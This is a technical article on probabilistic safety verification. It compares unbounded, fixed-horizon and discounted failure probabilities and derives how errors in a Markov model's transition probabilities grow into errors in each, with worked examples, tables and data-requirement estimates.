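# Discounted and fixed-horizon failure probabilities in safety verification from imperfect models

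## What do unbounded, fixed-horizon and discounted failure probabilities measure?

Probabilistic safety verification calculates how likely a system is to reach a state that its designers want it to avoid, such as a robot striking a wall, a protocol deadlocking or a reactor passing its temperature limit. Noise, component faults and the behaviour of other agents make the system's course uncertain. The verifier therefore derives a failure probability from a mathematical model of how the system moves from one moment to the next. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking, and control engineers call it stochastic reachability. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, face the same calculation when they ask whether a learned controller is safe.

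The model is almost never exact, and even small errors in its one-step probabilities can cause an error as large as 1 in the probability that the system ever fails. Two common remedies are to count only failures within T steps, or to give each failure less weight the later it occurs. Both make the result stable against small errors in the model, but they also change what it means.

### Three failure probabilities and their equations

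The simplest model is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a probability P(s, s′) of moving to each state s′ at the next step. These probabilities depend on the current state but not on how the system reached it. A Markov decision process adds actions, so the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to s′ also depends on the action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *J-P*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) call it a scheduler and let it depend on the whole history of visited states. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and fixing one turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

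The failure set F is a subset of the states. The failure time τ is the first step at which the system is in F, and it is infinite if the system never enters F. The verifier checks whether the failure probability is at most some tolerance α, such as 0.01. In a decision process, the verifier either fixes the policy first or considers the highest or lowest failure probability over all policies. "Failure probability" can still mean at least three things.

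The unbounded failure probability R∞ is the probability that τ is finite. It is 1 from a failure state and 0 from a state with no path to F. From every other state,

R∞(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · R∞(s′), summed over next states s′.

The probability of eventually failing from a non-target state s is the average of the same probability over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is. This gives a linear equation for each such state. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) describes the standard way to solve these equations. A graph search finds the states that cannot reach the target, their values are set to 0, and the remaining equations have exactly one solution. Without setting these values to 0, the equations can have many solutions, of which the true probability is the smallest. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value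 Iteration* (2025) gives the corresponding result that fixing the zeros makes the solution unique.

The fixed-horizon failure probability R_T is the probability that τ is at most T. Its recursion counts down the remaining steps. R_0 is 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, and for a state outside F,

R_T(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · R_{T−1}(s′).

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) uses the same backward recursion for systems with continuous states, and subtracts the result from one to get the probability of staying safe for the whole horizon. Many tools also use the recursion to approximate R∞. Value iteration, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes it, starts from 0 everywhere except the target and applies the equation repeatedly. For a chain, the T-th pass gives exactly R_T, and the limit is R∞.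 The truncation error after T passes is the probability of a failure after step T. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) bases its error bounds on this split of R∞ into arrivals at the target by step T and arrivals after it.

The discounted failure probability R_γ is the expected value of γ^τ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a run that never fails counting as 0. It is 1 in F, and outside F

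R_γ(s) = γ · Σ P(s, s′) · R_γ(s′).

With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1 counts as 0.99, a failure at step 100 as 0.37 and a failure at step 500 as 0.007. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps, is a rough measure of how far ahead failures still carry substantial weight. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies the same weighting inside linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "always p" and "eventually p". There, "eventually p" has value γ^n on a run where p first holds at position n, and "always p" has value 1−γ^n on a run where p first fails at position n. Some papers start discounting at a different step. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) gives a target reached at period t the value γ^(t−1), which only changes every value by one factor of γ.

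Since γ^τ is at most 1 on a failing run and 0 on the others, R_γ never exceeds R∞, and neither does R_T. For any fixed model, R_T approaches R∞ as T grows, and R_γ approaches it as γ goes to 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves the limit for R_γ.

### Model error and where it comes from

Let P̂ be the model and P the truth. For each state and action, the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The model error ε is the largest such distance over all states and actions. For a single state with three possible successors:

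- true probabilities: safe 0.90, degraded 0.08, failed 0.02
- modelled probabilities: safe 0.92, degraded 0.08, failed 0.00

The differences are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.02. The true and modelled probabilities of any event at the next step therefore differ by at most 0.02. Some papers instead compare the transition probabilities one at a time. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call two decision processes δ-close if no single transition probability differs by more than δ. Both measures give 0.02 in the example above, but they can differ when there are many successors. If ten transition probabilities are each off by 0.01, five too high and five too low, the largest single difference is 0.01 but the total variation distance is 0.05.

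Finite data is the most familiar source of error. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, points out that transition probabilities usually come from observation, while most of the theory takes them as given. Suppose a failure has probability 0.001 per step and an engineer records 1,000 steps. The record has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case an engineer who uses observed frequencies will estimate the failure probability as zero. With 3,000 steps, the chance of recording no failures is still 5%. A possible step towards failure that has probability zero in the model is called a missed transition.

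Abstraction is another source of error. To analyze a system with continuous states, a verifier often divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state, although the true probabilities vary within the cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian cover a method that tracks the resulting error by carrying upper and lower bounds through the calculation, which a chain with a single number per transition cannot do. A third source is the learned simulator. The system model in the same paper covers the case where a neural network predicts the next state and random noise is added. If the network has learned the wrong response in some region, the transition probabilities there are also wrong, and the error may extend to transitions that were not in the data.

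### A system that fails with probability p at each step

Take a system with one working state and one failed state. At each step it fails with probability p and otherwise carries on as before. It survives T steps with probability (1−p)^T, so

R_T = 1 − (1−p)^T.

The discounted value x solves x = γ(p + (1−p)x), which gives

R_γ = γp / (1 − γ(1−p)).

The unbounded failure probability x solves x = p + (1−p)x, which simplifies to px = p. If p is above 0, the only solution is x = 1. If p is 0, the equation becomes x = x, which every value from 0 to 1 solves, and the correct value is the smallest solution, 0.

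| p | R∞ | R_T, T = 100 | R_γ, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.497 |

If the model has p = 0 but the true value is p = 0.001, the model error ε is 0.001. The model's unbounded failure probability is then 0 while the true one is 1, the largest possible error. The error is 0.095 for the 100-step probability and 0.090 for the discounted probability at γ = 0.99. If the true p is instead one in a million, these two errors fall to about 0.0001, but the unbounded error is still 1.

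This happens because the system repeats the same step from the same state without limit. The model and the truth disagree by only 0.001 at each step, which few tests would detect, but the system is more likely than not to have failed after 693 steps, and the chance of failure reaches 99.3% after 5,000. A smaller positive p delays failure but leaves R∞ unchanged, because R∞ ignores when failure occurs. The same effect appears in the equations. With γ below 1, the equation at p = 0 is x = γx, whose only solution is 0, so the discounted value varies smoothly at p = 0. Without the discount, the equation at p = 0 does not determine x, and a graph search has to determine whether failure is reachable. A missed transition changes the search result from yes to no before any arithmetic begins, so extra numerical precision afterwards does not help.

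Chatterjee uses the same two-state chain to show that the failure is general. He calls two models structurally equivalent if they have the same set of possible transitions and differ only in the sizes of the probabilities. The unbounded value is continuous among structurally equivalent models, so the difference between two models' values shrinks to zero as the error does. If the models are not structurally equivalent, the difference can stay at 1 no matter how small the error is.

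A missed transition does not always cause a jump, though. If at each step a system fails with probability p, shuts down safely with probability q, and otherwise continues, then R∞ = p/(p+q). With q = 0.01, a model that misses a failure transition with p = 0.001 underestimates R∞ by about 0.091, and the error shrinks as p does. A jump requires a state or set of states that the system can never leave in the model. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves a related result for a simple class of chains with unknown parameters. If the chain has no cycles, the reachability probability is continuous in the parameters, even where some of them go to zero.

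The error can also be large when the model includes every possible transition. If q = 0.001 and the model has p = 0.0005 when the true p is 0.001, the computed failure probability is 0.333 and the true one is 0.5. This difference is more than 300 times the error in p. The growth of a small one-step error into a large long-run error is called error amplification, and the jump from 0 to 1 is its extreme case.

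The jump does not seem to be limited to toy chains. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that, over an infinite horizon, either the safe region contains a part that the system never leaves (an invariant set), or the probability of staying safe is 0, as happens when additive noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded. Suppose a controller halves the system's deviation at each step, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.08 is then added, and a deviation beyond 1 counts as failure. If the modeller cuts the noise off at six standard deviations, the system cannot fail, because the next deviation is at most 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98. With the full Gaussian, it fails with probability 1, even though the two noise distributions differ by only about two parts in a billion. That failure would take about 10^26 steps, so the R∞ of 1, though correct, does not help anyone decide whether to switch the system on.

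The jump also undermines methods that simplify a model before checking it. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study a standard measure of how differently two states behave, which verifiers use to decide when they can treat two states as one. In their opening example, a state s is at distance 0.05 from each of two other states, t and u. When they perturb the transition probabilities slightly, the distance to t grows in proportion to the perturbation, but the distance to u jumps to 1. The property that exposes this difference is "eventually reach an orange state". They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a given distance is continuous, so a verifier can identify which distances could jump this way.

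### Missed transitions and the choice of policy

In a decision process, the error affects the choice of action as well as the estimated probability. Alur and colleagues illustrate this in both their 2021 and 2023 papers with one safe state and two actions. In one world, the first action never leaves the safe state and the second leaves it with probability δ; in the other world, the roles are reversed. Always taking the harmless action keeps the system safe forever with probability 1, while always taking the other does so with probability 0. A learner can tell the two worlds apart only by seeing a departure, which takes about 3/δ tries for 95% confidence. That is 3,000 tries if δ is 0.001 and three million if it is a millionth, and a learner who doesn't know δ can't say in advance how many are enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always taking the wrong action raises the discounted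 failure probability by only 0.090 at δ = 0.001 and 0.010 at δ = 0.0001.

Alur and colleagues use examples of this kind in the 2021 paper to prove that no algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for "always stay safe" or for "eventually reach the target". A PAC guarantee bounds, with high probability, how often a learner proposes a policy that is not near-optimal, and the bound may depend only on the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted. Algorithms with such a guarantee do exist for discounted rewards. Weaker guarantees are still possible for the other two objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) presents an algorithm that, with probability one, proposes only optimal policies from some finite point onwards. This helps little if a learner must stop and certify a policy on a given date, because nobody can compute that point beforehand without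 knowing more about the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper that knowing the smallest non-zero probability is one way to solve this problem.

An error that makes every zero transition probability in a model positive does even more damage. Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, consider perturbing every transition probability in a reachability problem, including those that are zero. Every state then has some chance of moving to every other state under every action, so the system reaches the target with probability 1 under any policy and, in their words, "the problem has disappeared". If the target is the failure set, every policy fails with probability 1, and R∞ can no longer distinguish a careful controller from a reckless one.

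Christ and Yannakakis conclude that transition probabilities of zero should be kept at zero, since the application usually determines which transitions can occur. Chatterjee similarly argues that engineers typically know which variables a step can change and have to estimate only the probabilities. This argument is convincing for a protocol or a circuit, where someone has listed the possible transitions. It is much less convincing for a model fitted to data, where a transition may have probability zero only because nobody has seen it yet. Verifiers most often use a horizon or a discount factor for these fitted models.

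### What the two remedies change

Using a fixed horizon or a discount removes the jump. In the one-state system, R_100 and R_0.99 both go to 0 as p does, at a rate of roughly 100 times p, and general bounds for larger systems behave similarly. Both measures can also distinguish between systems that have the same R∞. Systems with p = 0.001 and p = 0.01 both have R∞ = 1, but their discounted values are 0.090 and 0.497, so the system that lasts longer has the lower value. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* gives a similar example with two actions that both reach the target with certainty. The actions are equal under the unbounded criterion, but a discount factor near 1 ranks one strictly above the other.

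But R_T and R_γ measure different things from R∞. R_T is the probability of failure by a time the verifier chose. R_γ is a weighted average over failure times. It can also be read, following *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), as the probability that failure occurs before a random deadline. A machine certain to break at step 101 has R∞ = 1, R_100 = 0 and R_0.99 = 0.36.

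None of that difference comes from model error. Suppose p = 0.001 is known exactly for the one-state system and the tolerance is α = 0.1. The system passes with a 100-step failure probability of 0.095 or a discounted one of 0.090, but its unbounded failure probability is 1, so it fails on that measure. Discounting protects against model error by giving distant failures little weight, and a fixed horizon does so by ignoring them. It remains to be shown when, if ever, the resulting probabilities support the claim that the system will not fail.

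## How large can the error become over a fixed horizon?

Over a fixed horizon, a small model error can still grow, but only at a limited rate. Suppose that, for every state and action, the true and modelled next-state distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other. Then the true and modelled probabilities of any event that depends only on the first T steps differ by at most

1 − (1−ε)^T,

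which is never more than Tε. Failure by step T is such an event, so the bound applies to R_T. It does not depend on the number of states, and it holds for any policy, as long as the same policy runs in the model and in the real system.

### Running the model and the truth together

The proof uses a coupling, which is a joint simulation of two random processes. Each process on its own has the correct probabilities, but the two share as many random outcomes as possible.

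In a single step from one state under one action, each possible next state has a true probability and a modelled probability. The smaller of the two, taken for every next state, gives the part that the two distributions share. These smaller values add up to 1−d, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions. With probability 1−d, the simulation draws one next state from the shared part and moves both processes there. With probability d, it draws a separate next state for each process from what remains of that process's distribution.

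In the earlier three-state example, the shared part is 0.90 for safe and 0.08 for degraded, so the two processes move together in 98% of draws. In the other 2%, the true system fails and the modelled one stays safe. Each process keeps its own probabilities, since the modelled one is safe with probability 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92.

We can repeat this for T steps, starting both processes in the same state. As long as they have followed the same path, the policy chooses the same action in both, even if the policy depends on the whole history. If the policy is random, both processes use the same random draw. The chance that they separate at the next step is therefore at most ε, and the chance that they are still together after T steps is at least (1−ε)^T.

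Two runs that have not separated by step T have visited the same states, so either both have failed or neither has. Their outcomes can differ only if they have separated, which has probability at most 1−(1−ε)^T. Each step adds at most ε to this probability, so it is at most Tε.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same (1−ε)^T by tracking the shared part of the two state distributions at each step. They measure error by the full L1 distance, which is 2ε, and the simulation lemma in their title is the corresponding result for discounted rewards. They contrast their proof with the more common one, which adds up the one-step errors. The sum, Tε, is accurate while it is small, but it exceeds 1 when T exceeds 1/ε, although two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The sum is too large because it adds another ε at every step, even for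 runs that have already separated.

The same error bound holds for the highest and lowest failure probabilities over all policies. If a designer picks the policy with the lowest failure probability in the model, its true failure probability exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most twice this bound, because the model's estimate may be too low for the chosen policy and too high for the best one. With ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the difference in R_T is at most 0.02.

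### How quickly the bound becomes useless

The one-state system shows that ε and T alone cannot give a smaller bound. If the model has p = 0 and the true value is p = ε, the modelled R_T is 0 and the true R_T is 1−(1−ε)^T, so the difference equals the bound. Lobel and Parr use the same kind of two-state system to prove that their bound is tight.

The error is often smaller when the model already includes the failure transition. If the per-step failure probability p is 0.001 in the model but 0.0011 in the true system, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is 0.632 in the model and 0.667 in the true system. These differ by 0.035, while the bound for ε = 0.0001 is 0.095.

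The table gives the bound for two sizes of model error. The last column shows how high the true R_T could be if the model's estimate is 0.01.

| ε | T | Tε | 1−(1−ε)^T | Largest possible true R_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.000 | 1 (no information) |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
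| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.642 |

The simple bound Tε reaches 1, and so becomes uninformative, when T = 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps for ε = 0.001 and 100,000 for ε = 0.00001. The exact form grows a little more slowly, but it passes 0.99 at about 4.6/ε, or 4,600 and 460,000 steps. The bound reaches a safety tolerance of α = 0.01 much sooner, after about 10 steps for the larger error and 1,000 for the smaller. Like these coupling bounds, barrier-function bounds, which cap the failure probability with a function of the state, commonly grow with the horizon.

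The error would grow even faster if the verifier counted every step spent in a failed state. Lobel and Parr also bound the error in total reward over a finite horizon, with a reward of up to 1 per step. For small ε, their bound is close to εT(T−1)/2, which grows with the square of T. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, their full bound allows the expected number of failed steps to be wrong by 368. R_T avoids this because it counts a failing run once, however long the system stays failed.

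### How much data a certificate needs

To certify a tolerance α over T steps, the verifier needs the modelled failure probability plus the error bound to be at most α. Even if the modelled probability is 0, ε can be at most 1−(1−α)^(1/T), which is about α/T for small α. This limit is about 10⁻⁵ for α = 0.01 over 1,000 steps, and about 10⁻⁹ for α = 0.001 over a million steps. A positive modelled probability lowers the limit, because the error bound can then be no larger than α minus that probability.

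For a missed transition, this accuracy translates directly into an amount of data. Suppose an engineer has observed n steps from a state and has never seen it fail. If the true failure probability per step is p, such a clean record has probability (1−p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20). So the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. Setting this equal to α/T gives

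n = 3T/α.

For T = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the engineer needs 300,000 clean observations. For T = 1,000,000 and α = 0.001, the number is 3 billion, which takes nine and a half years to collect at ten steps per second.

Testing the whole system without a model takes the same number of steps. If 3/α complete runs of T steps all end without a failure, the 95% upper bound on R_T is α, and those runs contain 3T/α steps. In the million-step example, that is 3,000 failure-free runs of a million steps each. So if only data can rule out the missed transition, the model does not reduce the amount of testing.

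Using a model can even increase the number of test runs needed. Suppose that any of 100 state-action pairs could hide a missed transition, and that the engineer bounds each one separately. All 100 bounds must hold at once, so the 3 in 3/α becomes the natural logarithm of 2,000, or 7.6, and the 100 allowances must add up to no more than α. If each test run visits the pairs as often as the deployed system will, this takes about 760/α runs instead of 3/α, but the engineer can also use the model to evaluate policies nobody has run yet. An engineer who knows from the design that a transition cannot happen needs no observations to rule it out.

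### Abstractions that are close but not equal

Total variation distance is of little use for a common kind of model, in which the verifier rounds the next state to the nearest point on a grid. If the true next state has a Gaussian distribution, it has probability 0 of landing exactly on a grid point, but the model's next state is always on one. So ε is 1 however fine the grid is.

*Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) avoids this problem by requiring the two systems to stay close instead of equal. It matches abstract states with true states whose outputs differ by no more than a fixed distance. From any matched pair, one step of a joint simulation must lead to another matched pair with probability at least 1−δ. δ therefore takes the place of ε in the coupling proof, and the fixed distance allows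 for rounding.

The calculation modifies the usual backward recursion on the abstract model. For a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target, it subtracts δ at every step and replaces any negative result with 0. For an upper bound, it adds δ at every step and caps the result at 1. It also enlarges or shrinks the target by the fixed distance, and subtracts or adds one more δ for the choice of initial state. A claim about failure needs the upper bound. The proof of the upper bound counts any loss of the match as reaching the target, which is cautious when the target is the failure set.

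In the one-state system with p = 0 in the model, the upper bound for T steps is (T+1)δ. This is slightly weaker than the coupling bound because the recursion adds the full δ even when the value is already high. The paper's toy example, a three-dimensional linear system that has to enter an interval and stay there for a few steps, has δ = 0.03. With this δ, the upper bound on a failure probability would reach 1 by step 33.

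Haesaert and colleagues extend the lower bound to an unlimited number of steps, but state the upper bound only for a fixed number. Their upper-bound recursion would give nothing useful if it ran forever, because each pass adds δ in every state, up to a cap of 1. After n passes, every value is at least nδ or has reached the cap. If δ is positive, all the values eventually reach 1, even in a model where failure is impossible.

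The lower bound for an unbounded horizon can remain informative if the system reaches the target quickly. For example, suppose a vehicle reaches its dock with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. With δ = 0.03, the robust value V solves V = 0.1 + 0.9V − 0.03, so V is 0.7, and the extra δ for the initial state reduces the bound to 0.67. The loss during the journey is 0.3, which is δ times the average journey of ten steps. If failure is permanent and the mission ends at the dock, the probability of failing before docking is at most 0.33, with no limit on the number of steps. If the chance of docking were 0.02 per step, which is less than δ, the lower bound would be 0.

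### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The coupling bound allows for the largest error at every step, always in the direction of failure. Real models' errors are usually less severe, and there are at least two ways to take advantage of this.

One way to get a tighter bound is to let the error vary between states. The two coupled runs can separate only when they visit a state-action pair where the model is wrong. The chance that they separate within T steps is therefore at most the sum, over all pairs, of the error at that pair times the expected number of visits to it, which the verifier can compute from the model. For example, suppose the model of the earlier system, which shuts down safely with probability 0.01 at each step, omits a failure transition with probability 0.001. The modelled system spends 100 steps on average in its working state, so if the model is exact about the shutdown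 state, the error is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 for any horizon. The true error approaches 0.091 as T grows. A bound that uses only the largest ε would be above 0.9999 at T = 10,000.

Interval models include this local detail in the calculation. *Filter-Based Abstractions for Safe Planning of Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) gives each transition its own range of probabilities and computes the worst case within those ranges over a finite horizon. The ranges cover numerical error in integrating Gaussian distributions, and the method handles models with tens of thousands of states and millions of transitions. A verifier could use the same kind of model to account for missing data by giving an unseen transition a range from 0 to 3/n. The result would still depend on T if the system keeps returning to the uncertain state.

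The second way uses the fact that random errors in estimated probabilities partly cancel over a long run. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a state that has two equally likely successors. Suppose the model, estimated from 10,000 samples, gives them probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, a typical error for that much data. Over 10,000 steps the coupling bound is essentially 1. In a run that goes to each successor 5,000 times, the moves to the second successor make the modelled probability of the run too high by a factor of 1.01^5000, or about 4 × 10^21. The moves to the first make it too low by almost the same factor, so the modelled probability is 0.61 times the true one. With 100 times as much data and an error a tenth as large, the ratio is 0.995.

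Li and colleagues show that most runs are balanced enough for this to work, and that the rest have little total probability. It is therefore enough to take a number of samples proportional to T for each state-action pair to get accurate T-step values. With the coupling bound, the number would be proportional to T², because the error of an estimated frequency shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size.

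But the errors from a missed transition don't cancel, because the model underestimates the chance of failure by the same amount at every visit. Li and colleagues ignore transitions with probability below about 1/T, because a run of T steps seldom uses them. Keeping the resulting error below α requires a cut-off of about α/T, which is the accuracy that the coupling bound already required. The objection is right about frequencies estimated from plenty of data, but it does not reduce the 3T/α observations needed for a transition that nobody has seen.

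### What "horizon-free" bounds count

Some results in reinforcement learning appear to contradict this, because they describe the data requirement as independent of the horizon. They apply to a learner that interacts with an unknown decision process in episodes of T steps, where rewards are nonnegative and total at most 1 per episode. R_T fits this setting because the probability of failure within T steps is the expected total reward when the reward is 1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise.

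Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy must grow in proportion to T. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with powers of log T. The algorithm reuses recorded transitions to simulate policies the learner has not tried, but its computing time is exponential. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gave an efficient algorithm with a much smaller bound on the number of episodes.

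Li and colleagues then removed T altogether, but their number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states. The same number of episodes is also enough to estimate the value of every policy at once, including policies that change over time, and this is closer to what a verifier needs than a single good policy. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, brought the growth down to a polynomial. They prove that with probability at least 1−β, the total shortfall in reward over K episodes, compared with the best policy, is at most

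O(√(S^9 A^3 K) · polylog(S, A, log K, log 1/β)),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and polylog stands for powers of logarithms. The 2020 bound by the same three researchers is O((√(SAK) + S^2 A) · polylog(SATK/β)), which still contains T inside the logarithm.

The table restates the results as numbers of episodes sufficient to find a policy within η of the best, omitting constants and logarithms of S, A, 1/η and 1/β.

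| Result | Episodes | Dependence on T |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S^5 A^4 / η^3 | powers of log T |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/η^2 + S^2 A/η | powers of log T |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S) / η^5 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S^9 A^3 / η^2 | none |

The bounds without T are far too large to use. With 10 states, 2 actions and η = 0.01, the last row gives 8 × 10^13 episodes, while the known lower bound, SA/η^2 up to a constant, gives 200,000. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the same question for a fixed data set, where the learner cannot choose what to try next, and also makes the comparison in episodes.

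All four rows count episodes, and an episode lasts T steps. Wang and colleagues count this way because a longer horizon provides more samples per episode. Li and colleagues count an episode in full even if the learner stops early. When they let the learner sample any state and action directly, they count in batches of T samples, and they note that every algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to T. So "horizon-free" means that the number of episodes needed does not grow with T, although the number of steps does.

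The requirement for a missed transition is horizon-free in the same sense. It takes 3/α clean episodes whatever the horizon T, and those episodes contain 3T/α steps in total. At α = 0.001, extending a certificate from 1,000 steps to a million still takes 3,000 clean episodes, but each must be a thousand times longer.

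## How large can the error become under discounting?

With a discount factor γ, the true and modelled values of R_γ differ by at most

γε / (1 − γ(1−ε)),

where ε is again the model error. For small ε this is about ε/(1−γ), or ε times the effective horizon. Like the fixed-horizon bound, it holds for any number of states and any policy.

The proof uses the earlier coupling, in which two runs that are still together stay together at the next step with probability at least 1−ε. Let Δ be the largest difference between the true and modelled R_γ over all starting points. If the runs stay together for one step, their remaining values differ by at most Δ. If they separate, the values differ by at most 1, since both lie between 0 and 1. The discount multiplies whatever follows by γ, so

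Δ ≤ γ(ε + (1−ε)Δ),

and solving for Δ gives the bound. The one-state system shows that no smaller bound in terms of ε and γ is possible. If p is 0 in the model and ε in reality, the modelled R_γ is 0 and the true one is exactly γε/(1−γ(1−ε)).

Discounting acts like a random deadline that ends the run with probability 1−γ at each step, so the error depends on how likely the two runs are to separate before the deadline. If ε equals 1−γ, separation and the deadline are equally likely at each step, and the worst-case error is about 1/2. The table compares the worst cases for ε = 0.001 when T equals the effective horizon.

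| γ | Effective horizon, and T | Largest error in R_γ | Largest error in R_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |

R_γ has the smaller worst case because its deadline varies. Late deadlines add less risk than early deadlines remove, since the chance of separating levels off as it approaches 1.

This advantage almost disappears when the bound is small enough to be useful. To certify a tolerance α when the modelled R_γ is 0, the verifier needs ε to be at most about α(1−γ). If only data can rule out a missed transition, establishing this limit on ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/(α(1−γ)) observations with no such transition among them. With α = 0.01, this is 30,000 observations at γ = 0.99 and 300,000 at γ = 0.999, the same as for fixed horizons of 100 and 1,000 steps.

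The error is smaller if the system spends little time in the states where the model is wrong. A more detailed bound multiplies the error in each state by γ and by the expected discounted number of visits to that state in the model, and sums the results. In the earlier example, the system shuts down with probability 0.01 per step, and the model omits a failure transition with probability 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the model has 50.3 expected discounted visits to the working state, so the detailed bound is 0.050, compared with a true error of 0.047 and a general bound of 0.090.

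### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually bound the error in a different quantity, the discounted sum of rewards. The system collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and its value V is the expected sum of γ^t times the reward at step t. The largest possible value is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a bound on the error in V in 2002, as part of their work on how a learner should explore an unknown environment. It is now called the simulation lemma. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its modern form, which in terms of total variation distance is

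|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε/(1−γ)².

Here V̂ is the value in the model and ε_R is the largest error in the modelled reward. Kearns and Singh bounded the error in each transition probability separately, and later researchers bounded the error in the whole distribution instead. In a system with 1,000 states, errors of 0.001 in each transition probability can add up to a total variation distance of 0.5.

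The usual proof compares the recursive equations for V and V̂. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let Δ now be the largest difference between V and V̂. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The wrong transition probabilities shift at most ε of the probability between next states, whose values differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so they add at most γε/(1−γ). The remaining difference comes from the values of the next states themselves and is at most γΔ. Together,

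Δ ≤ ε_R + γε/(1−γ) + γΔ.

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma. The second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from this division.

With exact rewards and ε = 0.001, the lemma's error bound is 9.9 at γ = 0.99, where V can be at most 100. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 999 and V can be at most 1,000. At γ = 0.9999 the bound is 99,990, even though V cannot exceed 10,000. Luo and colleagues cite the bound's quadratic growth with the effective horizon as the reason some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

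### A tight bound for summed rewards

The recursive proof gives too pessimistic a bound because it counts the same probability more than once. It assigns the largest possible difference to the share ε that moves to the wrong state, then adds γΔ for all the next states, including that share. The proof for R_γ avoided this by multiplying Δ by 1−ε.

Lobel and Parr avoid it by using the overlap between the true and modelled state distributions, which is at least (1−ε)^t at step t. If the modelled rewards are exact, the overlapping part earns the same reward in both systems. Only the rest can cause a difference, and it can contribute at most 1−(1−ε)^t at step t. Discounting these contributions and adding them up gives

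1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)).

If the rewards can also be wrong by ε_R, the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1−ε_R.

With exact rewards, the bound can also be written as

γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)).

The tight bound differs from the simulation lemma's bound only in the denominator, where one of the two factors of 1−γ becomes 1−γ+γε. The two bounds are nearly equal when ε is much smaller than 1−γ. Once ε exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is close to 1−γ when γ is near 1, the lemma's bound is larger than the largest possible value of V and is therefore uninformative. The tight bound never exceeds that value. For ε = 0.001, the tight bound is 9.0 at γ = 0.99, 500 at γ = 0.999 and 9,091 at γ = 0.9999.

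The bound is exact for a two-state system that always stays in the state where it starts. The first state earns a reward of 1 per step and the second earns nothing. In the model, the system moves from the first state to the second with probability ε at each step, and the first state's reward is only 1−ε_R. The true value of the first state is 1/(1−γ), while its modelled value is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε)). The transition error acts as an additional discount, lowering the factor from γ to γ(1−ε). With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, the effective horizon in the model falls from 1,000 steps to about 500.

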